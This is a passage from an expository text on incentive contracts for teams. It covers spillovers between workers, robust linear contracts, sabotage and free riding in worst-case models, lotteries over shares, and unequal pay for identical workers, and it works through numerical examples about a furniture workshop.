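In one example, two of four workers are specialists, with k = 0.3 and h = 0.15, and two are collaborators, with k = 0.15 and h = 0.3. The project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−Y), and each worker values a payment at its square root. When θ is close to zero, the specialists should earn about sixteen times as much as the collaborators, although they are only twice as productive.

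The factor of sixteen comes from squaring the productivity ratio twice. A more productive worker gets a stronger incentive from the same payment and also produces more with each unit of extra effort, so being twice as productive makes the specialists four times as good a use of the owner's next dollar. The owner therefore raises their pay until a dollar is worth four times as much to a collaborator as to a specialist. With square-root utility, the value of another dollar halves when pay quadruples, so the specialists' pay has to be sixteen times as high. The second squaring depends on the utility function, and the gap would be narrower if workers disliked risk more.

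Specialists earn more than collaborators when θ is low, all four workers earn about the same at intermediate values, and collaborators earn much more at high ones. If spillovers came close to their limit, the ratio of a specialist's pay to a collaborator's would approach one to sixteen.

An owner who ignores spillovers will overpay the specialists. Dasaratha and colleagues compare the best contract with the one that would be best without spillovers (θ = 0). They conclude that ignoring strong spillovers can cost the owner most of the potential profit, and that the loss is largest when the chance of success rises steeply with performance. Solving the model with their numbers for this example gives a much smaller loss. With θ = 3 and a success probability of 1 − e^(−ξY), the contract that ignores spillovers yields 1% to 3% less profit than the best one for ξ between 3 and 10.

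An owner who overlooks spillovers can lose a lot when they are stronger. In the example of the joiner and the finisher, such an owner has no reason to give away more than half of the takings. If she divides that half equally between them, she earns $3,890 a month instead of $4,190 at θ = 1, which is a small loss. At θ = 1.8 she earns about $6,400 instead of $14,800, because she should have given away 90% of the takings.

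Researchers could also test the formula by measuring people's standalone productivity and how much they help others, then checking whether pay depends on the squares and the product of the two, and whether helping others counts for more in industries with stronger spillovers. Measuring how much somebody helps others is the hard part, since the firm's output doesn't show it separately.

### When the owner misjudges the links

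An owner can use the balance condition without knowing everything about production. She could start from her current contract, estimate the links between workers, and move a little pay toward whoever has the highest product. Dasaratha and colleagues ask whether this advice is still good if her estimates are slightly wrong.

When spillovers are moderate, a reallocation of shares that looks clearly profitable on the estimated links between workers is also profitable on the true links, as long as the estimation error is small enough. This can fail when spillovers are strong and the team consists of separate groups.

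Suppose a firm has two pairs of workers, who each work only with their partner. In pair A, each person does 0.97 units more whenever his partner does one unit more. In pair B, the figure is 0.96. The owner observes everyone's productivity correctly but estimates the figures as 0.96 for A and 0.98 for B. On her estimates, another dollar does about 12% more good in pair B, but it actually does more than twice as much good in pair A as in pair B. Small errors matter because each round of responses is nearly as large as the one before, so the total depends on how far the figure is from one. In pair A, she estimates that distance as 0.04 when it is 0.03.

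If the true figures were 0.52 and 0.51 and she made errors of the same size, she would again favor pair B, but only slightly. This time a dollar there would do 6% less good than in pair A, so the mistake would hardly matter.

The problem largely disappears if the pairs also work with each other. In a connected team, strong spillovers raise everyone's centrality together, and an error in measuring them affects the size of the gain from a reallocation of shares more than whether there is a gain. Dasaratha and colleagues formalize this using the spectral gap, a standard measure of how close a network is to splitting into separate groups. If the gap isn't too small, the owner can split her estimated network into its dominant pattern and the remainder, and check the reallocation against each. If it passes both checks and her measurement error is small, it will raise performance. Strong spillovers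 are therefore hardest to use when a firm has to divide its incentive pay between two close-knit teams that rarely work together, such as two research groups developing different products.

### Complementarity across the whole team

Links between pairs don't describe every kind of teamwork. A film needs a script, a cast, a camera crew and an editor all at once, and no single pair accounts for the result. Economists often describe such production with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which measures how easily one person's effort can replace another's. If the elasticity is z and worker i's effort has weight γᵢ in production, Dasaratha and colleagues find that the best shares for risk-neutral workers are proportional to

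γᵢ^z.

Suppose the designer's weight is twice the finisher's, and z measures how easily one person's effort replaces the other's. At z = 3, the designer should get eight times as many shares as the finisher. At z = 1 (Cobb-Douglas production), she should get twice as many, and at z = 0.5, about 1.4 times as many. If their efforts are perfect substitutes, she should get all the shares. If output depends only on the smaller effort, they should get equal shares, because paying one person to work harder than the other doesn't raise output.

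Strong complementarity therefore makes pay more equal in the CES model, whereas in the four-worker example, increasing it first narrowed the pay gap and then reversed it. In the CES model, the team needs everyone's effort and nobody is especially good at helping others, so the owner mainly wants to avoid low effort from any one worker. In the four-worker example, some people help more than others, and strong spillovers make them the best people to pay. An owner who knows only that her workers complement one another can't tell whether to pay them more equally.

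### If fixed pay can take back the surplus

All these results assume limited liability, so the owner leaves a rent with everyone who holds shares. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2024) studies linear contracts without limited liability for workers who dislike risk. The owner uses the fixed payment to take back the whole surplus, as she did with the single risk-averse joiner, so she chooses the shares that create the largest total surplus.

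Collaboration also works differently. It lowers the cost of effort and leaves output as the plain sum of efforts, as when a colleague's hard work makes one's own less tiring. Worker i chooses

eᵢ = bᵢ + λ·Σⱼgᵢⱼeⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is 1 if j influences i and 0 otherwise, and λ is the strength of the influence. Here a worker responds to his colleagues even if he holds no shares. An owner can give strong incentives to the people with the most influence and let their effort spread, without making everyone else bear more risk.

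If workers don't influence each other, each should get the same share as a worker employed alone, which is a half when r = σ² = 1. If the joiner and the finisher influence each other with λ = 0.2, the best share rises to about 65% each, and the owner's profit from the two rises from $5,000 to $8,060 a month. Stock could not provide these shares, because together they exceed 100% of the firm. Each worker would also have to pay the owner about $6,370 a month for his share. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues compare contracts of this kind to franchises.

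The most central worker still gets the largest share, but the advantage is smaller than under limited liability. If the joiner and each of two colleagues influence each other, and those two don't affect each other directly, the best share is 83% for the joiner and 70% for each colleague. One person's share doesn't reduce another's in this model, so the owner has no reason to exclude anyone. When she has to divide a fixed amount of equity, she gives the joiner as much as the other two combined and can leave one of them out.

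The owner may have to leave workers some rents after all if she can't write a separate contract for each of them. Firms usually offer the same terms to everyone with the same job, even though one junior marketer may work with half the company and another with almost nobody. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues show that the owner can then set the common fixed payment to take the whole surplus only from the least connected person in the group. The others earn rents that grow with their connections. The owner may prefer to drop the least connected person, which lowers output but lets her reduce everyone else's fixed pay. Keeping a group whose members differ too much in their connections is never best for her.

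Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2011), in *Contracting with Synergies*, also treat a synergy as one person's effort making a colleague's effort easier. They find that an owner may do best to give a highly synergistic worker stronger incentives than his own output would justify, and they suggest this is one reason chief executives earn so much more than division managers. They also find that when the synergy between two people grows, the firm may drop a third whose own synergies haven't changed. The same happens in the three-person workshop with limited liability. If both of the upholsterer's links are 0.8, he holds 27% of the workers' equity when the link between the joiner and the finisher is 1, and none once their link reaches 1.6.

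## Is a fixed share the best form of contract?

So far the owner has chosen only how large a share to give and to whom. Standard theory offers little support for always using a share, which pays the same fraction of every dollar of output. Under the informativeness principle, which goes back to Holmstrom (1979), pay should depend on whatever reveals a worker's effort. Some levels of output are much better evidence of effort than others, and a fixed share doesn't adjust for this.

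### Paying only for telling results

Suppose the joiner works alone, doesn't mind risk and can't pay the owner anything. Half of all months are ordinary and bring in $10,000 however hard he works. The rest are either excellent, with takings of $20,000, or dead, with none. At effort e, the chance of an excellent month is e/2, so expected takings are $5,000 plus $10,000 times e. The effort costs him $10,000 times e²/2.

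With the best share, 25%, he chooses e = 0.25 and the owner expects $5,625 a month, only $625 more than if she paid him nothing. Much of the money is wasted because he collects $2,500 in every ordinary month, and ordinary months are just as likely when he idles. If she instead pays him $10,000 for an excellent month and nothing otherwise, he chooses e = 0.5 and she expects $7,500.

Dasaratha and colleagues prove a general version of this for teams. Their result uses a ratio for each outcome, which is the amount by which slightly better team performance raises the outcome's probability, divided by that probability. Workers who are indifferent to risk should be paid only where this ratio is highest. In the example, the ratio at e = 0.5 is 2 for an excellent month, zero for an ordinary one and negative for a dead one. Because everyone's effort contributes to one measure of performance, the ranking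 of outcomes is the same for the whole team. Workers who dislike risk should be paid in several outcomes, with more pay where the ratio is higher. With square-root utility, an outcome whose ratio is half as high should carry a quarter of the pay.

The $10,000 bonus is also a debt contract. The joiner owes the owner the first $10,000 of each month's takings and keeps the rest. Innes showed in 1990 that debt is the best contract quite generally when both sides are indifferent to risk, limited liability protects the worker, and the investor's return may never fall as output rises. Without the last condition, the best contract could leave the owner worse off in a very good month than in a good one. She would then have a reason to reduce output, like the outsider who profits when a team misses its target. A stock option pays off like the joiner's side of the debt, with the exercise price in place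 of the amount he owes.

Debt is a poor way to pay someone who dislikes risk, since it leaves him with nothing in every mediocre month. Firms also raise money by selling shares, which Innes's result doesn't explain. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) shows that a firm under a capacity constraint should sell debt and a fraction of its equity. Whoever runs the firm then keeps a fixed share of what remains after the debt is repaid.

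Mirrlees's rare and enormous penalties, discussed earlier as a remedy for teams, also work for a single risk-averse worker and are the most extreme alternative to a share. With normal noise, the ratio of marginal to total probability has no lower limit, so a sufficiently bad month is almost proof of idleness. For the risk-averse joiner with c = r = 1 and a variance of 1, the best share creates a surplus of $2,500 a month. Suppose the owner instead pays him a salary and fines him $136,000 if the month ends in a loss of more than $40,000. At first-best effort, that happens about once in 3.5 million months, and the surplus is $2,860. If she moves the trigger to a loss of $90,000 and the fine to $510,000, the surplus rises to $3,960. It approaches the first-best $5,000 as she makes the trigger and fine more extreme.

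Nobody could collect such fines. The scheme also depends on the owner knowing the exact odds of events that no workshop has ever seen.

### When a share is the only contract there is

The disagreement about form disappears if a project can only succeed or fail. A contract then consists of two numbers, pay for success and pay for failure, and two points always lie on a straight line. The owner does best to pay nothing for failure, so only the pay for success is left to choose. If success is worth $100,000 and the joiner gets $20,000 for it, we can call the $20,000 a 20% share, a bonus, or an option with an exercise price of $80,000, because all three pay the same amount in each outcome.

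This is why models of equity pay often assume two outcomes. One example is Dasaratha and colleagues' model, in which the owner divides shares by network position. A two-outcome model can explain who should hold shares, but not why the contract should be a share rather than an option.

With more outcomes, Dasaratha and colleagues find a separate condition for the best equity contract. The product of three factors should be equal across all workers who hold shares: a worker's productivity, his centrality, and the value to him of a slightly larger share, added up over all outcomes. If workers don't mind risk, the third factor is the same for everyone, so an owner who has to use equity still balances productivity against centrality and only spends more to get the same performance. If workers dislike risk, the third factor depends on what an extra dollar is worth to them at each outcome, and a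 share fixes in advance how their dollars are spread over the outcomes. The best equity contract can therefore divide money among them differently from the best contract of any form.

### A worker who watches the month unfold

The fine of $136,000 works if the joiner chooses his effort once, on the first of the month. But he sees the takings come in and can change his effort during the month. If he has worked properly until the fifteenth, he has on average brought in $5,000, and a loss of $40,000 by the end of the month is hardly possible. Idling from then on spares him effort he values at $2,500 and raises his chance of paying the fine to about one in ten billion. He would pay less than a dollar to avoid that risk, so he stops working.

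Holmstrom and Milgrom used this point to defend linear contracts in 1987. Their worker adjusts his effort continuously as output accumulates, the noise is equally strong at every moment, and he has the exponential utility that earlier sections assumed. Because his attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on what he has already earned, the owner faces the same problem every day, and the same incentive is best every day. Over the month, the daily payments add up to a fixed amount plus a constant fraction of total output. In their setting, a linear contract with the share given by the formula is therefore the best contract of any form. A target or a threshold would give the worker a strong incentive on some days and almost none on others, depending on how the month had gone.

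The argument doesn't extend to a worker with limited liability. Suppose the joiner makes two pieces a month, one after the other, and each sells for $10,000 with probability equal to his effort. He doesn't mind risk and c = 1. With a half share, he puts in 0.5 on each piece and the owner expects to keep $5,000. Now suppose she instead offers only a bonus of $12,500 for selling both. If the first piece doesn't sell, he gives up, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. If it does, he works hard enough to be certain of selling the second. The prospect of the bonus also raises his effort on the first piece to 0.75, and the owner expects to keep $5,625. She has to leave him a rent under either contract, but with the bonus, the rent he expects from the second piece also motivates him on the first.

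### Options the owner hasn't thought of

The other main defence of a fixed share assumes that the owner may know one way the joiner can do the job, but not every shortcut open to him. Carroll proposed in 2015 that she judge a contract by the profit it guarantees her, whatever else he might be able to do.

Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, restate the core of the argument with an example. A worker gets a quarter of his output, and the principal knows of an action that would give him an expected payoff of 1,500. Whatever he does, he must expect at least 1,500, so his pay is at least that much on average. The principal receives three dollars for every dollar he gets, so she can expect at least 4,500 on average.

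In general, if the action she knows about produces E on average at a cost of k, a worker with a share b gets at least bE − k, and the owner gets at least

(1 − b)·(E − k/b).

The owner's guaranteed profit is largest at b = √(k/E), where it equals (√E − √k)². Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, state both formulas. Suppose the joiner can certainly make $10,000 of furniture a month at a cost to him of $2,500. The best share is then a half, and it guarantees the owner $2,500. In the worst case, the joiner takes a shortcut that costs him nothing and brings in just over $5,000. He prefers it because his half is slightly more than the $2,500 he would have left after the cost of doing the job properly. He would turn down any shortcut that brought in less than $5,000.

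A debt contract gives a much weaker guarantee. If the joiner owes $5,000 a month and keeps the rest, he again has $2,500 left after doing the job properly. Suppose he can instead spend the month pursuing one speculative order, at no effort, which pays $20,000 slightly more than one time in six and otherwise yields nothing. He keeps $15,000 if it succeeds, so he expects a little over $2,500 and takes the gamble, while the owner expects about $830. With a half share, he would expect only about $1,670 from the gamble and would refuse it.

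Other contracts sometimes match the best guarantee of a linear contract. Here, a $5,000 bonus for takings of at least $10,000 also guarantees $2,500. Unlike the bonus, a share has the best guarantee whatever the owner knows.

Linear pay can also be best when the owner doesn't deal with the worker directly. In Walton and Carroll's model, the owner contracts with a supervisor, who then writes his own contract with the worker. Linear pay for the supervisor is still best if he knows all the worker's options, or if he knows more of them than the owner does and plans for the worst about the rest. It may not be best if he plans for the worst but knows no more than the owner. In general, their result requires that the possible responses to a contract be varied enough, and that they change with the contract as if they came from a single person maximising his expected pay net of costs. The owner's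 guarantee is highest when she deals with the worker directly, lower with a fully informed supervisor, and lowest with a partly informed one.

### Colleagues who can work against each other

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) applies the same test to teams, where unknown options include things workers can do to each other. The 2017 draft starts with a tournament between the joiner and the finisher. Whoever produces more wins a prize of, say, $5,000, and they split it if they tie.

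Suppose each of them can also sabotage the other, by hiding his tools or claiming his work, and the owner doesn't know this. Sabotage takes no effort and wins the prize against anyone who is working normally, but if both do it, the workshop produces nothing. They can't both work normally in equilibrium, because at least one of them would expect no more than half the prize and could get all of it by sabotaging the other. If one sabotages, the other gets nothing unless he does the same. So both do it, they tie at zero output, and the owner pays $5,000 for no furniture, which leaves her worse off than if she had offered no prize.

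A tournament sets the two workers against each other, but a much milder conflict has the same effect. Suppose the joiner and the finisher each get half of their own output, and each can make $10,000 at a cost of $2,500. Each is left with $2,500 if both work normally. Now suppose each can instead take credit for $10,000 without effort, while the other's output disappears. Doing this would give him $5,000, so both do it. If nothing gets made when both do it, the owner gets nothing.

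Dai and Toikka prove that a team can end up close to the worst possible result under any contract that lets two workers disagree about which of two results is better. Their proof adds options that take no effort, one after another. Each lets one worker move the result to something slightly better for him and worse for his colleague, who then has a similar option, and so on down the chain. The owner can rule this out only by aligning the workers' interests, so that whenever one worker's pay goes up, everyone else's goes up in proportion or stays the same. Otherwise she is guaranteed no more profit than if she paid nothing, even if she can measure each person's output perfectly.

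In a partnership, equity is the only aligned contract. The payments must add up to the takings and none can be negative, so every partner gets zero when the takings are zero. Let X be the highest possible takings. Alignment means that at any lower takings x, every partner receives the same fraction of what he would get at X. Because the payments add up to x, that fraction is x/X, so each partner's pay is a fixed share of x.

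If an outside owner keeps the remainder, alignment fixes only the proportions in which the workers divide their pay, so the total could still be a bonus or an option. Dai and Toikka treat the team as one worker and apply Carroll's argument to show that making total pay linear in takings gives the best guarantee. If every known action could lead to any level of takings and the guarantee is positive, no other form does as well.

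### What free riding does to the guarantee

Alignment prevents sabotage but not free riding, and free riding can leave a team with no guarantee. Suppose the joiner and the finisher are equal partners who could each make $10,000 with effort that costs them $2,500. If the joiner finds a way to avoid all of his effort, he is willing to let the takings fall by up to $5,000, because he bears only half of the loss. If the finisher does the same, the takings could fall from $20,000 to $10,000, while the partners save $5,000 of effort.

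In general, the guaranteed surplus of a partnership is E minus the sum of each partner's cost divided by his share. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs, so a partner whose job costs him nine times as much should get three times the share. With these shares, the partnership can count on

E − (√k₁ + √k₂ + … + √k_N)²,

and the guarantee is positive if and only if this is positive for some combination of actions that the designer knows the partners can take. An outside owner can guarantee herself a profit under exactly the same condition. According to Peng and Tang, that profit is (√E − Σ√kᵢ)². The table applies both formulas to workers who can each make $10,000 at a cost of $2,500, in dollars a month.

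| Workers | Surplus if all do the known job | Guaranteed surplus of a partnership | Owner's guaranteed profit | Workers' total share under the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1,720 | 71% |
| 3 | 22,500 | 7,500 | 540 | 87% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | none helps |

For a team of N identical workers, the condition is that each worker's output be worth more than N times what it costs him to produce. A workshop of five workers who each produce four times their cost does not meet this condition. Yet such firms exist and pay shares, so their owners either know more about what can go wrong than this model allows or aren't planning for the worst case.

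Dai and Toikka describe a setting where the caution makes more sense. An airline needs one pay scheme that works for many cabin crews. The members of each crew change constantly, and each crew faces weather, delays and passengers that head office can't specify in a contract.

Dai and Toikka also acknowledge a way around their result. The workers know the team's options, so the owner could ask each of them for a full list and write the best contract for it, paying nobody if the lists disagree. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, and the standard theory, with its bonuses and thresholds, applies again. Dai and Toikka exclude such schemes because they are studying an owner who wants one contract that doesn't change with circumstances. The scheme is also fragile, because workers who agreed on a false list would go undetected.

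### When the owner knows only averages

An owner may know exactly what her workers can do but not the odds of different results. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, assumes that she knows the average output at every level of effort and nothing else about its distribution. Linear pay has an advantage here because its average payment depends only on average output.

The proof is short when there is one measure of output. If output is always either zero or at its maximum, any contract performs exactly as the linear contract that pays the same at those two points. The linear contract performs the same under every distribution of output with the same averages, so the original contract's worst case is no better than what the linear one always delivers. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved this case in 2019 with a longer proof.

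In the example of the joiner with ordinary and excellent months, the 25% share earns the owner $5,625 even if she knows only that his average takings are $5,000 plus $10,000 times his effort. The $10,000 bonus for takings of $20,000 earns her $7,500 only if she is right about the odds of each kind of month. If every month brings in either $20,000 or nothing, the bonus amounts to a half share and earns her $5,000. In the worst case it earns her $2,500, because working makes his takings steadier and the bonus less likely, so he idles and occasionally collects the bonus anyway.

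Zuo's main contribution is to extend the result to several tasks with separate measures. He looks for a level of effort that some linear contract would persuade the worker to choose. That contract must pay at least as much as the original at every result and cost the same on average in the least favourable case. Such a level of effort always exists. The resulting linear contract pays a separate rate for each measure, so it is a set of commissions. It is an equity share only if the rates are proportional to the value of each task.

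Zuo calculates how much the owner loses by using a linear contract in a simple class of cases. When the cost of effort is quadratic and the benefit grows with the square root of effort, the owner's profit from the best linear contract is 79% of the first-best surplus. As the benefit gets closer to being proportional to effort, this share falls towards 50%, which is what the workshop owner gets from a risk-neutral joiner with limited liability.

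For teams, Zuo has a more striking result that depends on stronger assumptions. Here it is the workers who don't know the distribution. He requires their efforts to be an equilibrium under every distribution with the given averages, and he assumes that the team produces nothing if any one member does nothing. Then, if even one worker's pay is anything other than a fixed amount plus a constant fraction of output, the only such equilibrium is zero effort for everyone. This is because the best effort under nonlinear pay depends on the distribution, so no positive effort is best under all of them. But a worker with even a rough idea of the distribution would choose an effort to suit it, and members of real sales teams with bonus targets do put in effort.

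### Workers who can't touch each other's results

Dai and Toikka's argument depends on colleagues being able to hurt one another's results. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, Kambhampati (2024) objects that planning for every conceivable game is too cautious. An owner may know that her salespeople work separate territories and can't affect each other's sales, even if she doesn't know all their shortcuts. In that case, linear pay never gives her the best guarantee.

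Under the informativeness principle, the owner should pay each worker on his own results alone, since a colleague's sales carry no information about him. Suppose each can surely complete a $10,000 sale at a cost of $2,500. By Carroll's formula, a 50% commission guarantees the owner $2,500 per person. If she instead pays each worker $5,000 only when both succeed, each still gets $5,000 when both work, so a shortcut must still succeed just over half the time to tempt either of them. But if both take it, both succeed only about a quarter of the time, and she pays each about $1,250 on average instead of $2,500. She keeps about $3,750 per person, because each worker's shortcut also reduces his colleague's pay.

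That calculation assumes that there is only one shortcut. If there are several, the all-or-nothing bonus fails. When the joiner succeeds only half the time, the finisher's own success is worth half as much to him, so he accepts an even worse shortcut, and so on until the chance of success falls to zero. Kambhampati's later version, *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent Agents*, therefore uses a gentler contract. With the same numbers, the owner could pay each worker 45% of his own sales, plus another 10% of them for every $10,000 his colleague sells. The rate is 55% if the colleague does the job properly and 50% if he takes the worst shortcut. As long as the workers play reasonably, the owner earns at least as much as the 50% commission guarantees. She earns strictly more if they settle on the equilibrium that is best for her.

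This resembles a bonus pool, where the company sets the total by its overall results and divides it by individual contribution. Kambhampati notes that research has not found such pools particularly good for productivity, but on his account the owner still gains by paying less when things go badly. Contests such as a salesperson-of-the-year award do worse in the same model, never giving a better guarantee than the plain commission, because a worker whose colleague slacks finds it easier to win.

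Both papers recommend that pay depend on colleagues' results, but in different forms, and which is better depends on how the team works. If people build something together and could spoil each other's part, a fixed share of total output is safest. If they only work side by side, the owner can do better with pay that multiplies one person's results by another's.

### Drawing the share by lot

Another alternative to a fixed share is a linear contract whose share is chosen at random. Kambhampati showed in 2023 that an owner who doesn't know all the agent's options can slightly raise her guaranteed payoff by choosing at random between two shares. Peng and Tang work out the best lottery over shares and find that the gain can be far larger.

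For the joiner who can make $10,000 at a cost of $2,500, the owner should draw his share at random between zero and 62%, with an even chance that it is below 38%. This raises her guarantee from $2,500 to $3,820. If the job costs him $8,100, a random share raises her guarantee from $100 to about $470, and the ratio of the new guarantee to the old grows without limit as the cost approaches the value of the output. For the two-person team in the table, drawing the workers' combined share at random raises her guarantee from $1,720 to about $3,730.

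The lottery helps because the worst shortcut is different for each share. The shortcut that just tempts a worker with a 50% share brings in a little over $5,000, and it would not tempt him at 60%. At 30% the worst shortcut brings in only about $1,670, but he would choose the $5,000 one if both were available. So no single set of shortcuts is the worst for every share. Peng and Tang point out that the gain disappears if the available shortcuts can depend on the result of the draw. It seems more natural to suppose that the shortcuts exist before the draw, which favours the lottery. But few people would accept a job on these terms. Their most likely objection is the risk, and the model assumes that workers don't mind risk.

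### Is the worst case the right test?

Walton and Carroll concede that planning for the worst is a strong assumption, but they reply that it need not describe how owners decide. They use it to state precisely what is robust about linear contracts. Many kinds of contract are robust in some sense, so a proof that one kind gives the best guarantee sets it apart. They accept that this reply doesn't cover their models in which the supervisor also plans for the worst, because there the owner uses the assumption to predict what the supervisor will do.

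The reply explains why theorists find linear contracts interesting, but an owner still has to decide whether to use one. Dai and Toikka observe that the share with the best guarantee is generally not even the best share for an owner who knows what her workers can do. Whether she should want a guarantee depends on how far she trusts her own estimates. In the example of the excellent months, the bonus earns her $7,500 if she has the odds right and $2,500 at worst, while the share earns her $5,625 either way. She should choose the bonus if she thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that she is right, even if she assumes the worst case whenever she is wrong. An owner who has watched the same joiner for ten years might well be that confident. An owner writing a single contract for people she hasn't hired yet, to do work she can't fully foresee, has much better reason to offer a share.

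## Should equally able workers get equal shares?

An owner who wants the highest profit may give different shares to two equally good workers if one of them has more productive colleagues. She may also have reasons to do so when the two are alike in every respect.

The reasons are easier to see if each worker i either works, at a personal cost of kᵢ, or shirks, at no cost. The project brings in 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and its chance of success depends on who works. Everyone is risk-neutral, pay can't be negative, and a share is again equivalent to a bonus for success.

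### The cut-off share

Let P be the chance of success if everyone on the team works, and P₋ᵢ the chance if everyone except worker i does. If the others work, worker i is willing to work when bᵢP − kᵢ is at least bᵢP₋ᵢ, which means

bᵢ ≥ kᵢ/(P − P₋ᵢ).

His cut-off share is therefore his cost divided by the amount his effort adds to the probability of success. At that share, his rent is bᵢP₋ᵢ, which is what he would expect to collect if he idled while the others worked.

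*Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with two workers. Suppose the workshop is bidding for a hotel's order worth $100,000. The joiner's work adds 50 percentage points to the chance of winning it, the finisher's adds 25, and effort costs each of them $5,000. The cut-off shares are 10% for the joiner and 20% for the finisher. The more useful worker gets the smaller share because, at any given share, his effort raises his expected pay by more.

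### Whom to hire

The owner's profit is (1 − Σbᵢ)·P. In the example, she expects $52,500 if she hires both workers and $45,000 if she hires only the joiner. The finisher adds $25,000 to expected takings, but she pays him $15,000 and pays the joiner another $2,500, so she gains only $7,500. If the finisher's effort cost him $10,000, his cut-off share would be 40% and her profit with both would fall to $37,500. She would then hire only the joiner, although the finisher would still add $25,000 to expected takings at a cost of $10,000.

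With ten candidates, the owner can check all 1,024 possible teams, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Even when each worker adds a fixed amount regardless of who else works, finding the best team is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without computing time rising very steeply as the list of candidates grows. In this additive case, however, a practical method can get as close to the best profit as the owner likes. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) extends such methods to teams whose contributions add up only until they reach a cap.

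Workers are often substitutes, meaning each adds less when more colleagues are working. In that case, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best profit every time, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. But *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim, 2022) gives a fast method that always secures at least a fixed fraction of the best profit, however many candidates there are.

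Their method gives each candidate a price of ½√(kᵢP*), where P* is the best team's chance of success, according to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey of this research. The owner doesn't know P*, but she can try a range of guesses. The best team's shares add up to at most one, and when workers are substitutes, the amounts its members add to its chance of success sum to at most P*, so their prices sum to at most P*/2. The owner looks for the team with the highest chance of success minus total price. That difference must be at least P*/2, since the best team's difference is at least that large.

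Each member of the team the owner finds adds at least his price, since otherwise she would do better without him. His cut-off share is then at most four times his price divided by P*. If she removes members until the team's chance of success is about P*/8, the remaining shares add up to at most a half. Removing people doesn't raise anyone else's cut-off, because with substitutes each remaining worker matters more. The owner keeps about P*/16, and the best possible profit is at most P*. If one worker accounts for so much of the output that removing him would push the chance of success too far below P*/8, she can hire him alone.

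A sixteenth is a poor result for an owner who could have earned the whole, so the guarantee is mainly useful as a floor. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) shows that with substitutes the owner's best profit is also at least a fixed fraction of the largest surplus the team could create. The most profitable contract therefore produces at least that fraction of the surplus.

In 2025 the same four researchers extended the method to workers who choose among several tasks, and again guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best profit when the tasks are substitutes. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues proved in *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) that guaranteeing 70% of the best profit in that setting is NP-hard, even for an especially well-behaved kind of substitutes.

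### When effort can take any value

If workers can choose any amount of effort, the best shares for identical workers may be very unequal. Zuo (2024), in *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production*, gives an example in which two workers' outputs simply add up. If a worker puts in effort that costs him a, he produces 1.5·a^(2/3), so with a share b he chooses a = b³ and produces 1.5·b². The owner's profit is

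1.5·(1 − b₁ − b₂)·(b₁² + b₂²),

which is largest when one worker gets two thirds and the other gets nothing. She earns 0.22, twice as much as she could with equal shares.

Whether equal shares are best depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. Here, doubling a worker's share quadruples his output, so the owner earns more by concentrating the shares. With the quadratic cost of earlier sections, effort is proportional to the share, and the owner earns the same however she divides a given total. If the cost rose more steeply, effort would grow more slowly than the share, and equal shares would be best.

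Equal shares are also best for identical workers whose efforts complement each other. Zuo considers Cobb-Douglas production, in which each worker's effort is raised to an exponent and the results are multiplied. Each worker's best share equals the exponent on his effort, so identical workers get identical shares. For a wider range of complements, Zuo shows that the owner can use standard software to find the best way to divide a given total share, then compare totals.

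But with Cobb-Douglas production, output is zero if either worker does no work. So whatever their shares, there is an equilibrium in which neither works because each expects the other not to. Zuo sets this equilibrium aside.

### Paying for certainty

In 2004, Winter centred an argument for unequal pay on that kind of equilibrium. Suppose the hotel order needs both the joiner and the finisher to do their parts well. Working costs each of them $10,000 and ensures that his part succeeds, while a worker who idles succeeds half the time. The chance of winning the order is then 0.25 if neither works, 0.5 if one does and 1 if both do.

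Each worker adds 0.5 when the other works, so his cut-off share is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. At those shares, the owner keeps $60,000 if both work. But if the joiner expects the finisher to idle, his effort adds only 0.25, and his 20% share of that is worth $5,000, half the cost of the effort, so he idles too. The same is true of the finisher, so both idling is a second equilibrium. The owner then expects $15,000, less than the $25,000 she would expect if she had offered no shares.

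To rule this out, the owner has to make one worker willing to work even if the other idles. That takes a share of 0.1/0.25, or 40%. Once the finisher knows that the joiner has 40% and will certainly work, 20% is enough for him. Each share must be slightly higher to break ties. The owner keeps $40,000. Equal shares would have to be 40% each, which would leave her $20,000. The joiner gets twice as much as an identical colleague because his share must also be large enough for the finisher to count on him working.

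The gaps in pay widen as the team grows. In lecture slides on the paper, *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), the best bonuses for three workers whose efforts cost 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 are about 8, 4 and 2. The worker with the lowest cost gets the largest bonus because applying the largest multiple to the lowest cost keeps total pay down. In the hotel example, three workers with effort costs of $10,000 each would need shares of 80%, 40% and 20%. These add up to 140%, so the owner couldn't use shares to rule out joint shirking.

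Winter proved that the cheapest scheme must pay every worker a different amount if and only if each additional worker's effort adds more than the last. When efforts are substitutes, pay doesn't have to differ, and Hatakeyama (2025) gives a short proof of this in *Incentives and discrimination*. With substitutes, a worker's effort matters at least as much when colleagues idle as when they work, so a share that motivates him when they all work also motivates him when some or all of them idle.

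Complementarity favors equal shares in Zuo's examples, where the owner can count on the better equilibrium, and unequal shares in Winter's, where she has to guard against the worse one. How much she needs to guard against it depends on the workers. With 20% each, both prefer the equilibrium in which they work, since it is worth $10,000 to each instead of $5,000. Winter shows that if workers can agree on what to do, equal pay at the cut-off is again the best scheme. Two people who share a bench could probably agree, but two departments that have never met might not.

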